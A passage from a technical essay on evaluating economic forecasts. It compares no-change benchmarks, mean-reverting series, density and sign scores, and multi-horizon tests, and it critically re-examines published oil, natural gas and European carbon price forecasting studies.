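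For effective rates, by contrast, the model had significantly smaller squared errors than the end-of-month forecast in 56% of countries for real rates and 37% for nominal rates. The 83 countries share trading partners, so their results aren't independent, but chance is unlikely to explain shares this large. The results were similar when McCarthy and Snudden kept only countries with flexible exchange rates.

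Earlier studies would probably have missed this predictability even with the right benchmark, because they fitted their models to monthly averages. Such models beat the end-of-month forecast on squared error for real effective rates in only 10% of countries. The older literature therefore used a benchmark that was too easy to beat and models that were too weak, and the two faults partly offset each other. For real bilateral rates, the median model fitted to averages tied with the month-average forecast one month ahead. The same kind of model fitted to end-of-month rates had errors 12% smaller, close to the 13% reduction from using the end-of-month rate alone as the forecast.

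It is less clear why effective rates are predictable. They may slowly return to a normal level. Alternatively, the last daily value may sometimes contain a temporary error, perhaps because one partner's currency was quoted late or spiked for a day. This would make the end-of-month forecast less accurate and so easier to beat, without making the underlying exchange rate predictable.

As a rough check, suppose the daily series is a random walk plus independent daily noise. To raise the relative RMSFE to 0.96 or 0.97, the noise would need a standard deviation about 2.4 times that of a normal day's shock. Daily noise of that size would lower the success ratio to about 66%, but the median success ratios for effective rates are 72% and 69%. Occasional large spikes fit these figures better, since they can dominate the squared errors while affecting few signs. The comparison is loose, because the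 median country for one measure need not be the median for the other. Using the average of the last few days as a benchmark would help to separate the two explanations. If the models still beat it, the case for real predictability would be stronger.

For real effective exchange rates, no model had significant directional accuracy against the end-of-month forecast in more than 30% of countries, about half the share with significant gains in squared error. A forecaster who needs only the sign should therefore expect less help from these models than the squared-error results suggest.

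### When last month's average is still a fair benchmark

Some series have no daily values. For the refiners' cost of imported oil, for example, the US government publishes only a monthly figure. If a forecaster has only averages, the month-average forecast is a fair version of "no change", and a model that beats it uses the same information better. But beating it doesn't show that the underlying price is predictable. If the monthly figure averages something that moves like a random walk, the IMA(1,1) forecast is a better benchmark, because it already includes the 6.7% gain from averaging. Franses recommends it for economic series more generally, partly because a random walk seldom fits them well.

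When a series has no daily data, a related daily price can sometimes be used to estimate its closing value. Benmoussa and colleagues did this for the refiners' cost by assuming it moved in line with West Texas Intermediate. If West Texas Intermediate averaged $80 last month and closed at $84, while the refiners' cost averaged $76, the estimate is 76 × 84/80 = $79.80. This adjustment cut the one-month mean squared error by 29% compared with the month average. Anyone forecasting the refiners' cost could have made it, so the month average was an easy benchmark to beat even for a series with no daily data.

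The average may also be better when single daily values are very unreliable. In the random-walk example with noise, the end-of-month forecast remains better until the standard deviation of the noise exceeds 2.6 times that of a normal day's shock. Noise that large is unlikely for a heavily traded commodity or currency, but more plausible for a market with few trades or an index that combines prices recorded at different times.

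An organisation that already uses last month's average in its projections has a practical reason to keep it as a benchmark, because the comparison shows how much a new model would improve on its current method. It should also include the latest daily price. If that price forecasts as well as the model, the organisation can get the same improvement without building one.

The choice of benchmark matters less for point forecasts a year ahead, where the random walk implies a difference in RMSFE of only 1.3%, but it can still affect a close comparison. At twelve months, a model that beats the month average by 1% hasn't matched the end-of-month price, and a success ratio of 55% requires no forecasting skill.

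Forecasters sometimes finish before the end of the month. If they finish on the 20th, the matching benchmark uses the price on the 20th, and the benchmark for the current month's average also includes the daily prices already recorded that month. A month-end price would give the benchmark information that the forecasters didn't have, which would make their forecasts look worse than they were.

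## A series that returns to its mean: the scores from one to twelve months ahead

For a random walk, the choice between two versions of "no change" matters most one month ahead. Other series drift back to a long-run mean, as inflation tends to do when a central bank has a credible target. For these series, the mean is a second natural benchmark, and a forecast's apparent skill a year ahead depends heavily on which benchmark the researcher picks.

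The simplest such series is a first-order autoregression. Suppose an inflation rate averages 2% in the long run, and each month's gap from 2% is 0.9 times the previous gap plus a new shock with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On average, 0.9ʰ of today's gap is left after h months, so the best forecast is

forecast = 2 + 0.9ʰ × (current rate − 2)

If inflation is 4% now, this gives 3.8% one month ahead, 3.1% six months ahead and 2.6% twelve months ahead.

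### Skill that grows and shrinks at once

The long-run variance of this inflation rate is V = 0.4² / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.84. A forecaster who always predicts 2% has an error variance of V. The no-change forecast has an error variance of 2V(1 − 0.9ʰ), because the current and future rates both have variance V and their covariance is 0.9ʰ × V. The best forecast's error variance is V(1 − 0.9²ʰ), which is V minus the variance of the forecast itself. Dividing by the no-change variance gives

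mean squared error ratio = (1 − 0.9²ʰ) / [2(1 − 0.9ʰ)] = (1 + 0.9ʰ) / 2

For the sign, the correlation between the predicted and realised change is √((1 − 0.9ʰ)/2). If the shocks are normal, the arcsine formula from the previous section gives

success ratio = 1/2 + arcsin(√((1 − 0.9ʰ)/2)) / π

| Horizon | RMSFE, best forecast | RMSFE, no-change | RMSFE, always 2% | Best relative to no-change | Best relative to always 2% | Success ratio |
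|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 57% |
| 3 months | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 62% |
| 6 months | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 66% |
| 12 months | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 70% |

The best forecast's errors more than double between one and twelve months ahead. Its lead over the no-change forecast still grows, because the no-change forecast includes no narrowing of the gap from the mean and so its errors grow even faster. Its lead over the mean forecast shrinks because the best forecast moves towards the mean of 2%.

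A forecaster who knows only the mean and predicts 2% every month has the same success ratio as the best forecaster at every horizon, because both predict a fall whenever inflation is above 2% and a rise whenever it is below. The success ratio therefore doesn't reflect the difference in their RMSFEs, which at one month is 2.3 times as high for the constant forecast as for the best forecast. At twelve months the constant forecast's RMSFE is 17% below that of the no-change forecast, and the best forecast's is 20% below.

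A study that reports a 20% gain over the no-change forecast and a 70% success ratio a year ahead may have found only that the series returns to its mean. This is real skill, because this inflation rate rises as often as it falls, whereas always forecasting a rise gets a high success ratio for stocks simply because they drift upward. But almost none of the skill comes from current news. Adding a constant forecast to the comparison, equal to the mean estimated only from data available at the forecast origin, would show how much of it does.

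The success ratio also depends on where the series starts. When inflation starts at 4%, the chance that it will be lower in twelve months is 95%, compared with 56% when it starts at 2.2%. A decade with several inflation surges will therefore make every forecaster who expects a return to the mean look more skilled than they are, provided the mean hasn't moved.

### Volatility that fades back to normal

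Suppose next month's shock has a standard deviation of 0.20 in calm periods and 0.53 in turbulent ones. If both are equally common, the variance still averages 0.16. Each month the variance moves a fifth of the way back to that average. As with stock returns, tracking volatility changes only the width of the density. The table treats every forecast distribution as normal.

| Horizon | Error standard deviation, starting calm | Starting turbulent | Log score gain from tracking volatility | CRPS gain |
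|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 5.4% |
| 3 months | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 2.8% |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 1.1% |
| 12 months | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The gain disappears for two reasons. By the twelfth month, only 9% of the initial gap in variance is left. The early shocks, whose size the forecaster knew best, have also largely died out, because the series returns to its mean. If volatility took years to return to normal, the gain would last longer.

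### What matters more a year ahead

Errors in the parameters matter more at longer horizons. With ten years of data, the sample mean of this series has a standard error of about 0.35 points. Using it in place of the true mean raises the expected squared error by 0.8% at one month and by 8% at twelve. The best forecast's advantage over forecasting the true mean at twelve months is also 8%.

The estimated coefficient also affects the forecasts, more at twelve months than at one. Starting from 4%, forecasters who estimate it at 0.85 and 0.95 predict 3.7% and 3.9% for next month, both with an error standard deviation of 0.40. For twelve months ahead, they predict 2.3% and 3.1%, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.08. Forecasters who treat their estimates as exact will usually produce density forecasts that are too narrow at this horizon.

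The density can also become more skewed as the horizon lengthens. If the series is the logarithm of a price, monthly shocks are 8%, and the current price of 100 is its normal level, the price density's 90% point one month ahead is 10.8 above 100 and its 10% point is 9.7 below. Twelve months ahead the distances are 25.3 and 20.2, so a symmetric density fits much less well. Skewness in the monthly shocks themselves fades with the horizon if the shocks are independent, because they partly average out, leaving only about a third of the skewness after twelve months.

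### Oil prices: the median and the tails

Oil prices give a first check on these patterns. In *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026) estimate separate equations for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of refiners' real cost of imported oil. They score each quantile with the quantile penalty that underlies the CRPS. The table gives their scores for 2008 to early 2025, relative to the no-change forecast, with either an index of macroeconomic uncertainty or one of global economic activity as a predictor.

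| Horizon | 10% point, uncertainty | 10% point, activity | Median, either | 90% point, uncertainty | 90% point, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.92–0.93 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 2 months | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| 3 months | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 12 months | 0.87 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.32 |

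At the median, the ratio is simply the ratio of mean absolute errors. If oil behaved like the inflation example, it would fall towards 0.80 at twelve months. Instead the gains appear in the first two months and then vanish, which looks much more like a random walk. (The model forecasts growth rates, so it isn't well placed to find a slow return to a normal price level.)

Even the early gain is modest, given that the benchmark is last month's average. Bjørnland and colleagues say they couldn't use the closing price because they adjust for inflation with a monthly index. Yet Benmoussa and colleagues' estimate of the closing value cut the RMSFE for the same series by about 16% one month ahead. Averaging alone would account for about 3 percentage points of the 7% or 8% gain here.

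With the uncertainty index, the model's lower-tail score is still 13% better at twelve months. Better knowledge of volatility probably doesn't explain this, because such knowledge fades within months and should be nearly useless at that horizon. It would also have helped with the upper tail, where this model did worse at every horizon. The index may therefore help predict price falls. Alternatively, the model may place both outer points too low, which would have improved its lower-tail score in a period with three large price collapses. Counting how often the price fell below the 10% point would help distinguish between these explanations.

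The poor twelve-month scores may be partly due to the method. To forecast twelve months ahead, the model applies its 10% coefficients at every step, which amounts to a one-in-ten bad month twelve times in a row. The chance of such a year is far below one in ten.

The paper also scores the lower tail during price collapses alone, where one ratio at twelve months is as low as 0.29. These scores are subject to the forecaster's dilemma, so the full-sample figures are more reliable.

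A model with stochastic volatility beat the quantile model in the upper tail, at the 90% point, for every predictor and horizon in the main comparison. With a measure of financial uncertainty as the predictor, combining the two models using weights based on their past scores improved on the stochastic volatility model alone by about 10% in the lower tail and 3% in the upper.

### Oil prices: density gains larger than point gains

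Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, combine five models of the same refiners' cost, with weights that change every month. Their method gives more weight to models whose forecasts differ from the others. These are its gains over an older method without that feature:

| Horizon | RMSFE | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 15% | 0.21 |
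| 3 months | 11% | 18% | 0.37 |
| 6 months | 10% | 18% | 0.45 |

If the densities had only become narrower in line with the smaller errors, the CRPS would have improved by the same 10% or 11% and the log score by about 0.12. The extra gain must come from more realistic widths or shapes, and it grows with the horizon. (The paper reports the log score gains as 24% to 34%, but such percentages depend on the units of the price.)

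There are reasons to doubt gains this large. The new method's RMSFE is 43% below that of no-change at one month and 29% below at six. If daily prices were a random walk, even a forecaster who knew the closing price could gain only 27% and 3% at those horizons. Each of the five models has an RMSFE within 4% of no-change at one month, and equal weights do no better than the best of them. Weighting such similar forecasts could produce a 43% gain only if the weights favored whichever model was about to be right. Luo and colleagues also chose the method's starting values by their CRPS, apparently on the same months they then scored. It would be worth checking whether the outcomes were used to set the weights before the forecasts were scored.

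The equal-weight benchmark also has an odd log score: 2.99, against an average of 1.95 for the five models, although a mixture of densities can't score worse than the average of its components. Averaging one random draw from each model, instead of mixing the densities, would explain this. It makes the density too narrow by a factor of √5, which for normal forecasts worsens the log score by about 1.2 and the CRPS by 10%. The actual losses are 1.0 and 8%.

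### Natural gas: a price that does return, slowly

*Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* covers 325 forecast origins from 1997 to 2024. An autoregression like the one above, fitted to the log of the real gas price, had these mean squared errors relative to a no-change forecast. The second row shows (1 + φʰ)/2, with the coefficient φ set here to 0.968 to match the twelve-month figure.

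| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratio | 0.987 | 0.956 | 0.899 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.871 |
| Formula | 0.984 | 0.953 | 0.911 | 0.872 | 0.837 | 0.727 |

The fit is close for the first year, so slow mean reversion is enough to explain the growing lead over no-change. After that, the actual gains stop growing. One likely reason is that the normal price isn't fixed. The autoregression's twelve-month squared errors were 46% larger than those of no-change when the price started above the 90th percentile of its own history, where forecasting a return to normal should have helped most, and 38% smaller from other starting prices. There were 73 of these high-price origins for the one-month forecasts, and similar origins for longer horizons.

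The study's own model allows for bubbles that either continue or collapse. A neural network learns the model's forecast densities from simulated prices. When starting prices were high, the median of these densities had squared errors 31% lower than those of the no-change forecast at twelve months.

The network's density forecasts beat those of the autoregression, which assumes normal shocks to the log price, mostly at longer horizons. At one month the autoregression has a slightly better CRPS, 0.167 against 0.171, and leads on five of seven measures. At twelve months the network's CRPS is 5% lower and its log score is better by 0.20. This fits the argument that the shape of the distribution matters more at long horizons, but the differences aren't decisive. A procedure that discards models clearly worse than the best kept both models at twelve months on both scores.

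*Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) describes a check that needs no benchmark. If forecasts make the best use of their information, the expected quantile score can't improve as the horizon gets longer, and the same must hold for the CRPS. The gas network's CRPS improves from 0.563 at 18 months to 0.542 at 21. This may be noise, but the gas study uses a separately trained network for each horizon, and the 2023 paper lists using different models at different horizons as one cause of such reversals.

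### Testing several horizons at once

A researcher who tests twelve horizons separately has twelve chances of a false positive, and may find one model better at two and five months and the other at three. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposes two joint tests. The first checks whether a forecast is better on average across horizons, so better results at some horizons can offset worse results at others, and the second checks whether it is better at every horizon.

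The average test is a Diebold-Mariano test on the weighted average of each month's score differences. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) applies the idea to eight horizons and 33 target years, and for inflation all four versions of the test gave p-values below 0.5%. In the inflation example, equal weights let the long horizons dominate, because the best forecast's expected squared error is 4.8 times as large at twelve months as at one. Quaedvlieg suggests giving less weight to horizons with more variable score differences.

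The test of whether one forecast is better at every horizon uses the smallest of the Diebold-Mariano statistics. It finds the critical value by resampling blocks of consecutive months, keeping all horizons of a month together. If two forecasts were equally good and the statistics at twelve horizons were independent, the smallest would exceed −0.77 in 5% of samples, so −0.77 would be the 5% critical value. A forecast could then pass as better at every horizon even though it did slightly worse at some. In practice the statistics are correlated across horizons, which raises the critical value, though it can still be negative.

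This calculation assumes that the forecasts are equally good at every horizon. Suppose instead that one forecast is far better than the other at eleven horizons and only equal at the twelfth. The smallest statistic will nearly always be the twelfth, which exceeds −0.77 in 78% of samples, so the test would usually indicate an advantage that doesn't exist. In one of Quaedvlieg's own simulations, a forecast that was worse at one horizon passed the 5% test in up to 20% of samples. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) propose a replacement in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*. A cautious researcher can also require every statistic to exceed 1.64, but will then miss many real advantages.

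Neither of Quaedvlieg's tests covers expanding estimation windows, so neither applies to the oil study by Bjørnland and colleagues or to others that use such windows. Adding horizons can also make an advantage harder to detect. In simulations where the average difference in accuracy stayed constant but its variance grew with the horizon, the test for superiority at every horizon detected the better forecast less than half as often with twenty horizons as with one.

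*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) extends the idea of the fluctuation test by searching over horizons and periods together for any spell in which one forecast did better. Its critical values allow for the much larger search.

### The longest informative horizon

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, ask when a forecast stops being better than the long-run mean. They test one step ahead, then two, and stop at the first horizon where they find no evidence of an advantage. An ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is too weak here, because the constant mean is nested in most forecasting models. They therefore prefer a regression:

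outcome = β₀ + β₁ × forecast + error

If β₁ is above zero, the forecast contains information about the outcome. In a simulation with 50 forecasts that were informative only one step ahead, this test detected the information in 61% of samples, while the ordinary test detected it in 12%.

Breitung and Knüppel applied their tests to average professional forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area and found little information beyond two to four quarters. The limit for economic growth was about two quarters. Such limits depend on how researchers define the series. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work in which forecasts of quarterly growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while those of year-on-year growth were informative for about four. A year-on-year figure six months ahead already includes six months of known data.

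If a test finds no information in a forecast, that doesn't prove there is none. In the inflation example, the correlation between the best twelve-month forecast and the outcome is 0.28. A one-sided 5% test would detect this correlation 93% of the time with about 115 independent observations. Because neighbouring months of this series are so alike, the test would need roughly 1,100 months of data, or 90 years, to detect it as often.

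### Choosing a score for each horizon

The studies don't settle which score a user should choose. The pairings below are a judgement based on the consequences of a wrong forecast for each decision.

| Decision | Horizon | Score | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy fuel now or wait a month | 1 month | Profit from the call, with the success ratio as a check | Latest daily price |
| Set aside cash against a bad month | 1–3 months | Log score, and the quantile score at the level the reserve must cover | No-change with current volatility |
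| Set an annual budget | Average of the next 12 months | RMSFE of that average | No-change and the long-run mean |
| Set interest rates | 1–12 months and beyond | Weighted average over horizons, with the weights fixed in advance | Long-run mean or inflation target, and no-change |
| Insure against a price spike next year | 12 months | Quantile score in the upper tail | Past distribution of twelve-month changes |

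Someone setting aside cash for next month should care more about a good volatility model than a slightly better point forecast. For next year's insurance, they would do better to question the estimated mean and the shape of the upper tail. A budget needs both point benchmarks because a price may not return to its old level, and the gas record shows how costly it can be to assume that it will.

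## The European carbon price: one series scored all three ways

Bastianin and colleagues forecast the price of European emission allowances and score the same models on their point, sign and density forecasts. Each allowance lets its owner emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. The European Union caps the total number, lowers the cap every year and lets companies trade allowances, so the price depends on industrial activity, energy markets and policy.

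### Ten models over 58 months

The target is the monthly average of daily futures prices, adjusted for inflation. The data cover 136 months, and the last 58 (December 2018 to September 2023) form the evaluation sample.

The baseline model is a Bayesian VAR of three growth rates: the real carbon price, emissions and industrial production. Its prior pulls the coefficients towards zero unless the data strongly support other values. The factor models replace industrial production with one, two or three factors, which summarise 20 predictors such as energy prices, the output of polluting industries, demand at allowance auctions and the weather. The first factor mostly follows industrial production and the price of natural gas. The large models include all 20 predictors separately. Each specification has a one-lag and a three-lag version, which makes ten models in total.

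The supplement adds simpler benchmarks, including a random walk with drift, which assumes that the price will keep growing at its average past rate. The table gives each model's RMSFE relative to that of the no-change forecast, then its success ratio. The baseline and one-factor models have one lag, and the large model has three.

| Horizon | Random walk with drift | Baseline | One factor | Large model |
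|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.004 / 59% | 1.051 / 55% | 1.060 / 55% | 1.271 / 62% |
| 2 months | 1.003 / 64% | 1.034 / 55% | 1.041 / 55% | 1.242 / 57% |
| 3 months | 1.000 / 62% | 1.037 / 57% | 1.050 / 55% | 1.390 / 60% |
| 6 months | 0.974 / 69% | 1.000 / 69% | 0.992 / 69% | 1.454 / 60% |
| 9 months | 0.955 / 79% | 0.967 / 79% | 0.961 / 79% | 1.544 / 71% |
| 12 months | 0.952 / 81% | 0.937 / 79% | 0.942 / 79% | 1.689 / 72% |

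One month ahead, all ten models had errors 5% to 27% larger than those of the no-change forecast, yet they predicted 55% to 62% of the signs correctly. The large model with three lags had the worst RMSFE of the ten but tied for the best success ratio. Twelve months ahead, the baseline model had the smallest errors, 6.3% below those of the no-change forecast, and predicted 79% of the signs correctly.

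The large model's failure comes more from its prior than from its predictors. When Bastianin and colleagues switched to the horseshoe prior, which shrinks weak coefficients much harder, the large model's twelve-month errors went from 69% above those of the no-change forecast to 4% below. The one-factor model's one-month errors went from 6% above to 0.3% above. Averaging the forecasts of several small models helped less. The best average was still less accurate than the no-change forecast at horizons up to five months, and about as accurate as the baseline at twelve months.

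The emissions data could have leaked future information into the forecasts. Companies report verified emissions only once a year, so the researchers estimated monthly values from annual totals, which means that each January value reflects the whole year. To check for a leak, they dropped emissions from the models. The density scores hardly changed, and several improved slightly, so a leak probably doesn't explain the gains.

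### Where stochastic volatility helps

The study scores density forecasts with the weighted CRPS, using separate weights for the centre, the right tail and the left tail. It compares the baseline, one-factor and two-factor models with versions that add stochastic volatility. The next table shows how adding stochastic volatility changed the baseline model's scores. A minus sign means a lower error or density score, which is better.

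| Horizon | RMSFE | Centre | Right tail | Left tail | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.8% | −2.5% | −1.8% | −0.6% | 55% to 57% |
| 2 months | +0.4% | +0.2% | −0.7% | +3.2% | 55% to 60% |
| 3 months | +1.0% | +1.5% | +1.4% | +2.4% | 57% to 62% |
| 6 months | +2.9% | +0.9% | +1.9% | −0.3% | 69% to 69% |
| 9 months | +4.6% | +1.9% | +2.6% | +1.2% | 79% to 79% |
| 12 months | +7.4% | +5.4% | +4.6% | +2.6% | 79% to 81% |

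Stochastic volatility improved every score at one month. At longer horizons it made most of them worse, though the success ratio never fell.

Bastianin and colleagues explain that stochastic volatility helps when turbulence persists, whereas the carbon price jumped abruptly during the pandemic and the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the point forecasts got worse. At twelve months the RMSFE rose by 7.4%, more than any of the density scores. Since the CRPS normally rises in step with the RMSFE, the densities probably scored worse because their centres were further from the outcomes, not because their widths were less realistic. At one month, the centre score improved by more than the RMSFE, which suggests a gain from better widths.

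Stochastic volatility did improve forecasts of emissions themselves. It lowered the baseline's twelve-month RMSFE from 13% above that of a no-change forecast to 7% below it.

The best of the six models depends on the score. In this table, "SV" stands for stochastic volatility.

| Horizon | RMSFE | Success ratio | Centre | Right tail | Left tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Baseline SV | Baseline SV | Baseline SV | Two factors | Baseline SV |
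| 2 months | Baseline | Baseline SV and two factors SV | Baseline | Baseline SV | Baseline |
| 3 months | Baseline | All three SV models | Two factors | One factor | Baseline |
| 6 months | One factor | All tie | One factor | One factor | Baseline SV |
| 9 months | One factor | All tie | One factor | One factor | One factor |
| 12 months | Baseline | All three SV models | Baseline | Two factors | Baseline |

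At twelve months, the three models with stochastic volatility rank as the top three on signs and the bottom three on every other score. Their lead on signs is only one month, with 47 correct calls out of 58 against 46. Many of the other wins are just as narrow. For example, at nine months, the one-factor model beats the baseline in the left tail by 2.2821 to 2.2823.

The two tail scores also overlap more than their names suggest. The study scores 19 quantiles, from the 5% point to the 95% point. The right-tail score weights each quantile by the square of its level, which puts half of the total weight on the 75% point and below. No quantile above the 95% point is scored, so these scores can't show whether a model gave realistic odds of a one-in-a-hundred price spike.

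The density tables also lack a simple benchmark, such as a no-change forecast with a width based on past errors. They rank the six models against each other but don't show whether any of them is better than such a benchmark.

### A larger gain in the 2024 version

In an earlier version of the study, *What drives the European carbon market?* (Bastianin, Mirto and colleagues, 2024), the results looked much stronger. Twelve months ahead, the baseline model's errors were 18% smaller than those of no change, and it called 90% of the signs correctly. The 58 target months were the same. Several things changed between the versions:

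- The 2024 version forecast the price at the end of the month, and the 2026 version forecasts the monthly average.
- The 2024 version describes 21 predictors and the 2026 version 20, although the categories listed in 2024 also add up to 20.
- The 2026 version adjusts energy prices, the auction price and the stock index for inflation before using them as predictors.
- The 2026 version specifies that the point forecast is the mean of the simulated prices, while the main text of the 2024 version gives only the formula for turning logs into prices.
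- The 2026 version adds the large models, the alternative prior, the averaged forecasts and a full set of results for the nominal price.

The predictors can't explain most of the gap. An autoregression that uses only the price had a twelve-month relative RMSFE of 0.830 in 2024 and 0.950 in 2026. A standard ARIMA model, which has no prior, rose from 0.831 to 0.946. The cause must have affected every model, so it is either the price series or a calculation that all the models share.

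Switching from end-of-month prices to monthly averages affected every model, but it should matter little over twelve months, because the two series change by nearly the same amount. For a random walk, the variance of the twelve-month change is only about 3% lower for averages than for end-of-month prices.

The inflation adjustment is another candidate, though Bastianin and colleagues don't mention it as one. The 2024 version puts the peak of the real price at almost €120 in early 2023. A real price in 2015 euros should be lower than the market price, because consumer prices had risen by about a fifth since 2015. But futures averaged about €87 in January 2023, according to Serbia Energy's *Europe CO2 emission rights futures slide to an average of 67.4 euros/MWh*, and auction prices averaged €83.60 over that year, according to Argus Media's *EU ETS auction revenue decreases in 2024* (2024).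 Dividing by 1.2, as the adjustment requires, would take a market price of €144 to reach €120. Multiplying by 1.2 would take only €100. (The 2026 version repeats the figure of almost €120, but the axis of its main price chart ends at €90.)

If someone multiplied by the price index instead of dividing, inflation would add to the price's growth instead of being subtracted from it. The 2026 results for the nominal price, which has no adjustment, should then fall about halfway between the two sets of real-price results. For the baseline model, they do:

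| Horizon | 2026, real price | 2026, nominal price | 2024, real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.000 / 69% | 0.959 / 74% | 0.915 / 78% |
| 9 months | 0.967 / 79% | 0.915 / 81% | 0.857 / 83% |
| 12 months | 0.937 / 79% | 0.877 / 84% | 0.818 / 90% |

The density scores are also consistent with this explanation. At twelve months, the baseline's right-tail score was 41% higher in 2024 than in 2026, and multiplying instead of dividing would have made late prices 44% higher (1.2² = 1.44).

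This evidence is circumstantial, and only the code could settle the matter. Neither version reports the effect of each change separately, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. The gap does show how sensitive the headline result is to such choices. Even within the 2026 version, using the nominal price instead of the real one raises the twelve-month gain from 6% to 12%.

### Did the models just keep saying "up"?

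Bastianin and colleagues treat a success ratio above 50% as a gain over the no-change forecast. The following checks use their published tables but are not part of their study.

At horizons of six months and longer, the baseline and all the one-lag factor models have identical success ratios, although their point forecasts differ. The random walk with drift has the same ratio as the baseline from five to eleven months, and one more correct forecast at twelve. It predicts a rise whenever the average past growth rate is positive, which must have been true at nearly every origin in such a strong market. If it was true at all of them, the price rose in 47 of the 58 twelve-month spans, and always predicting a rise would have been right 81% of the time.

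The baseline was right 79% of the time. Suppose it said "up" in every month except one, and was wrong in that one. The success ratio expected from calls unrelated to the outcomes would be

0.81 × 0.98 + 0.19 × 0.02 = 0.80

which is slightly above what the baseline achieved. The study doesn't list the individual calls, so other patterns are possible, and equal ratios don't prove equal calls. But the study's index of upward price pressure, which estimates the chance that the price will exceed its maximum of the past year, also signalled rising prices almost throughout. On this evidence, the 79% success ratio gives no reason to think that the models can tell a coming rise from a coming fall.

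The rule for choosing the sign makes constant "up" calls more likely. The study takes the sign from the mean forecast, which at twelve months and a volatility of 50% a year is about 13% above the median. If a density's median were 10% below today's price, its mean would be 2% above today's price, and the study would count the forecast as "up" even though the density gives a rise only a 42% chance. At this horizon and volatility, a forecast counts as "down" only if its median is more than about 12% below today's price.

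The drift also accounts for most of the gain in point forecasts. At twelve months, the random walk with drift had errors 4.8% smaller than the no-change forecast's, compared with 6.3% for the baseline. Emissions and industrial production therefore reduced the twelve-month RMSFE by only 1.6% beyond what a forecaster could get by extending the past average growth rate. Up to ten months ahead, the drift forecast had smaller errors than the baseline. The one-factor model did slightly better than the drift forecast at eight months and from ten months on, but never by more than 1.3%.

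In the 2024 version, by contrast, the other models seemed to have skill well beyond following a trend, since the random walk with drift had a twelve-month relative RMSFE of exactly 1.000 and predicted only 43% of the signs correctly. Those figures are hard to explain, because a drift estimated from a strongly rising price should have been clearly positive and should have changed the RMSFE.

A forecast that relies on an upward trend fails when the trend stops, and this one stopped soon after the evaluation sample ended. In January 2024, futures were 22% cheaper than a year earlier (Serbia Energy cites data from AleaSoft, a forecasting company), so a twelve-month forecast of "up" made in January 2023 was wrong. Argus Media reports that the average auction price fell from €83.60 in 2023 to €64.76 in 2024. It recovered by 13% in 2025, then prices fell by 29% in three months in early 2026, according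 to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026). Scoring the same models on these later months would test their sign forecasts much better, because a forecaster could no longer do well just by saying "up".

### The one-month signs

The one-month success ratios of 55% to 62% correspond to 32 to 36 correct calls out of 58. Always saying "up" would have given 34. Repeating last month's direction would also give about 34 on average if daily carbon prices followed a random walk, because averaging daily prices into monthly ones is enough to make that rule right 58% of the time. The best models therefore called two more months correctly than these two rules, which need no knowledge of the carbon market, and the baseline called two fewer.

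Averaging may not have helped here, however. The ARIMA(0,1,1) model in the supplement is the IMA(1,1) forecast, the best forecast of an averaged random walk. For such a series, it should have reduced the one-month RMSFE by about 3% and predicted 58% of the signs correctly, but its errors were 7% larger than those of the no-change forecast and it predicted exactly half the signs correctly. Chance could easily explain the low success ratio, because with 58 months the standard error is 6.6 percentage points. Success ratios were similar for most models in the 2024 version, which uses end-of-month prices and so rules out any help from averaging. The baseline predicted 55% of the signs correctly in both versions.

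The study's no-change benchmark is last month's average price, which makes the point forecasts look better than they are. If the carbon price behaved like a random walk, using the latest daily price instead would have lowered the benchmark's RMSFE by 27% at one month. The baseline's RMSFE would then have been 44% higher than the benchmark's, rather than 5% higher. At twelve months, the baseline's gain over the benchmark would have shrunk only from 6% to 5%.

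### Which months count most

The study fits its models to growth rates but scores them in euros. The carbon price was around €25 in 2020 and averaged about €84 at auction in 2023. A forecast 20% too low misses by €5 at the first price and €17 at the second, where the squared error is eleven times as large. Adjusting for inflation reduces the ratio to about eight.

The RMSFE therefore depends mostly on the last two or three years of the sample, and a model's accuracy in 2019 has little effect on it. The CRPS has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it doesn't square the errors. This weighting makes sense for a company with a fixed number of tonnes to cover, because a 20% miss costs more when allowances are expensive. Errors in the logarithm of the price are more useful for judging which model better captures how the market behaves, because they give a 20% miss the same weight at any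 price. Success ratios aren't affected, because each month counts equally.

### How much 58 months can prove

Twelve-month forecasts overlap, so 58 of them cover fewer than five separate years. For 58 forecasts at this horizon, the small-sample correction to the Diebold-Mariano test multiplies the statistic by 0.80. A value of 2.0 becomes 1.6 and is no longer significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test.

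It is no surprise, then, that few of the study's tests reject. In the main comparison of ten models at six horizons, not one of the 60 RMSFEs is significantly better than that of no change, even at the 10% level. Only one of the 60 success ratios passes the Pesaran-Timmermann test at that level: the large model's 62% at one month. If no model had any skill and the tests were independent, about six would pass by chance. (The test has little to work with when nearly all the calls are "up", which may be why none of the ratios near 80% passes.)

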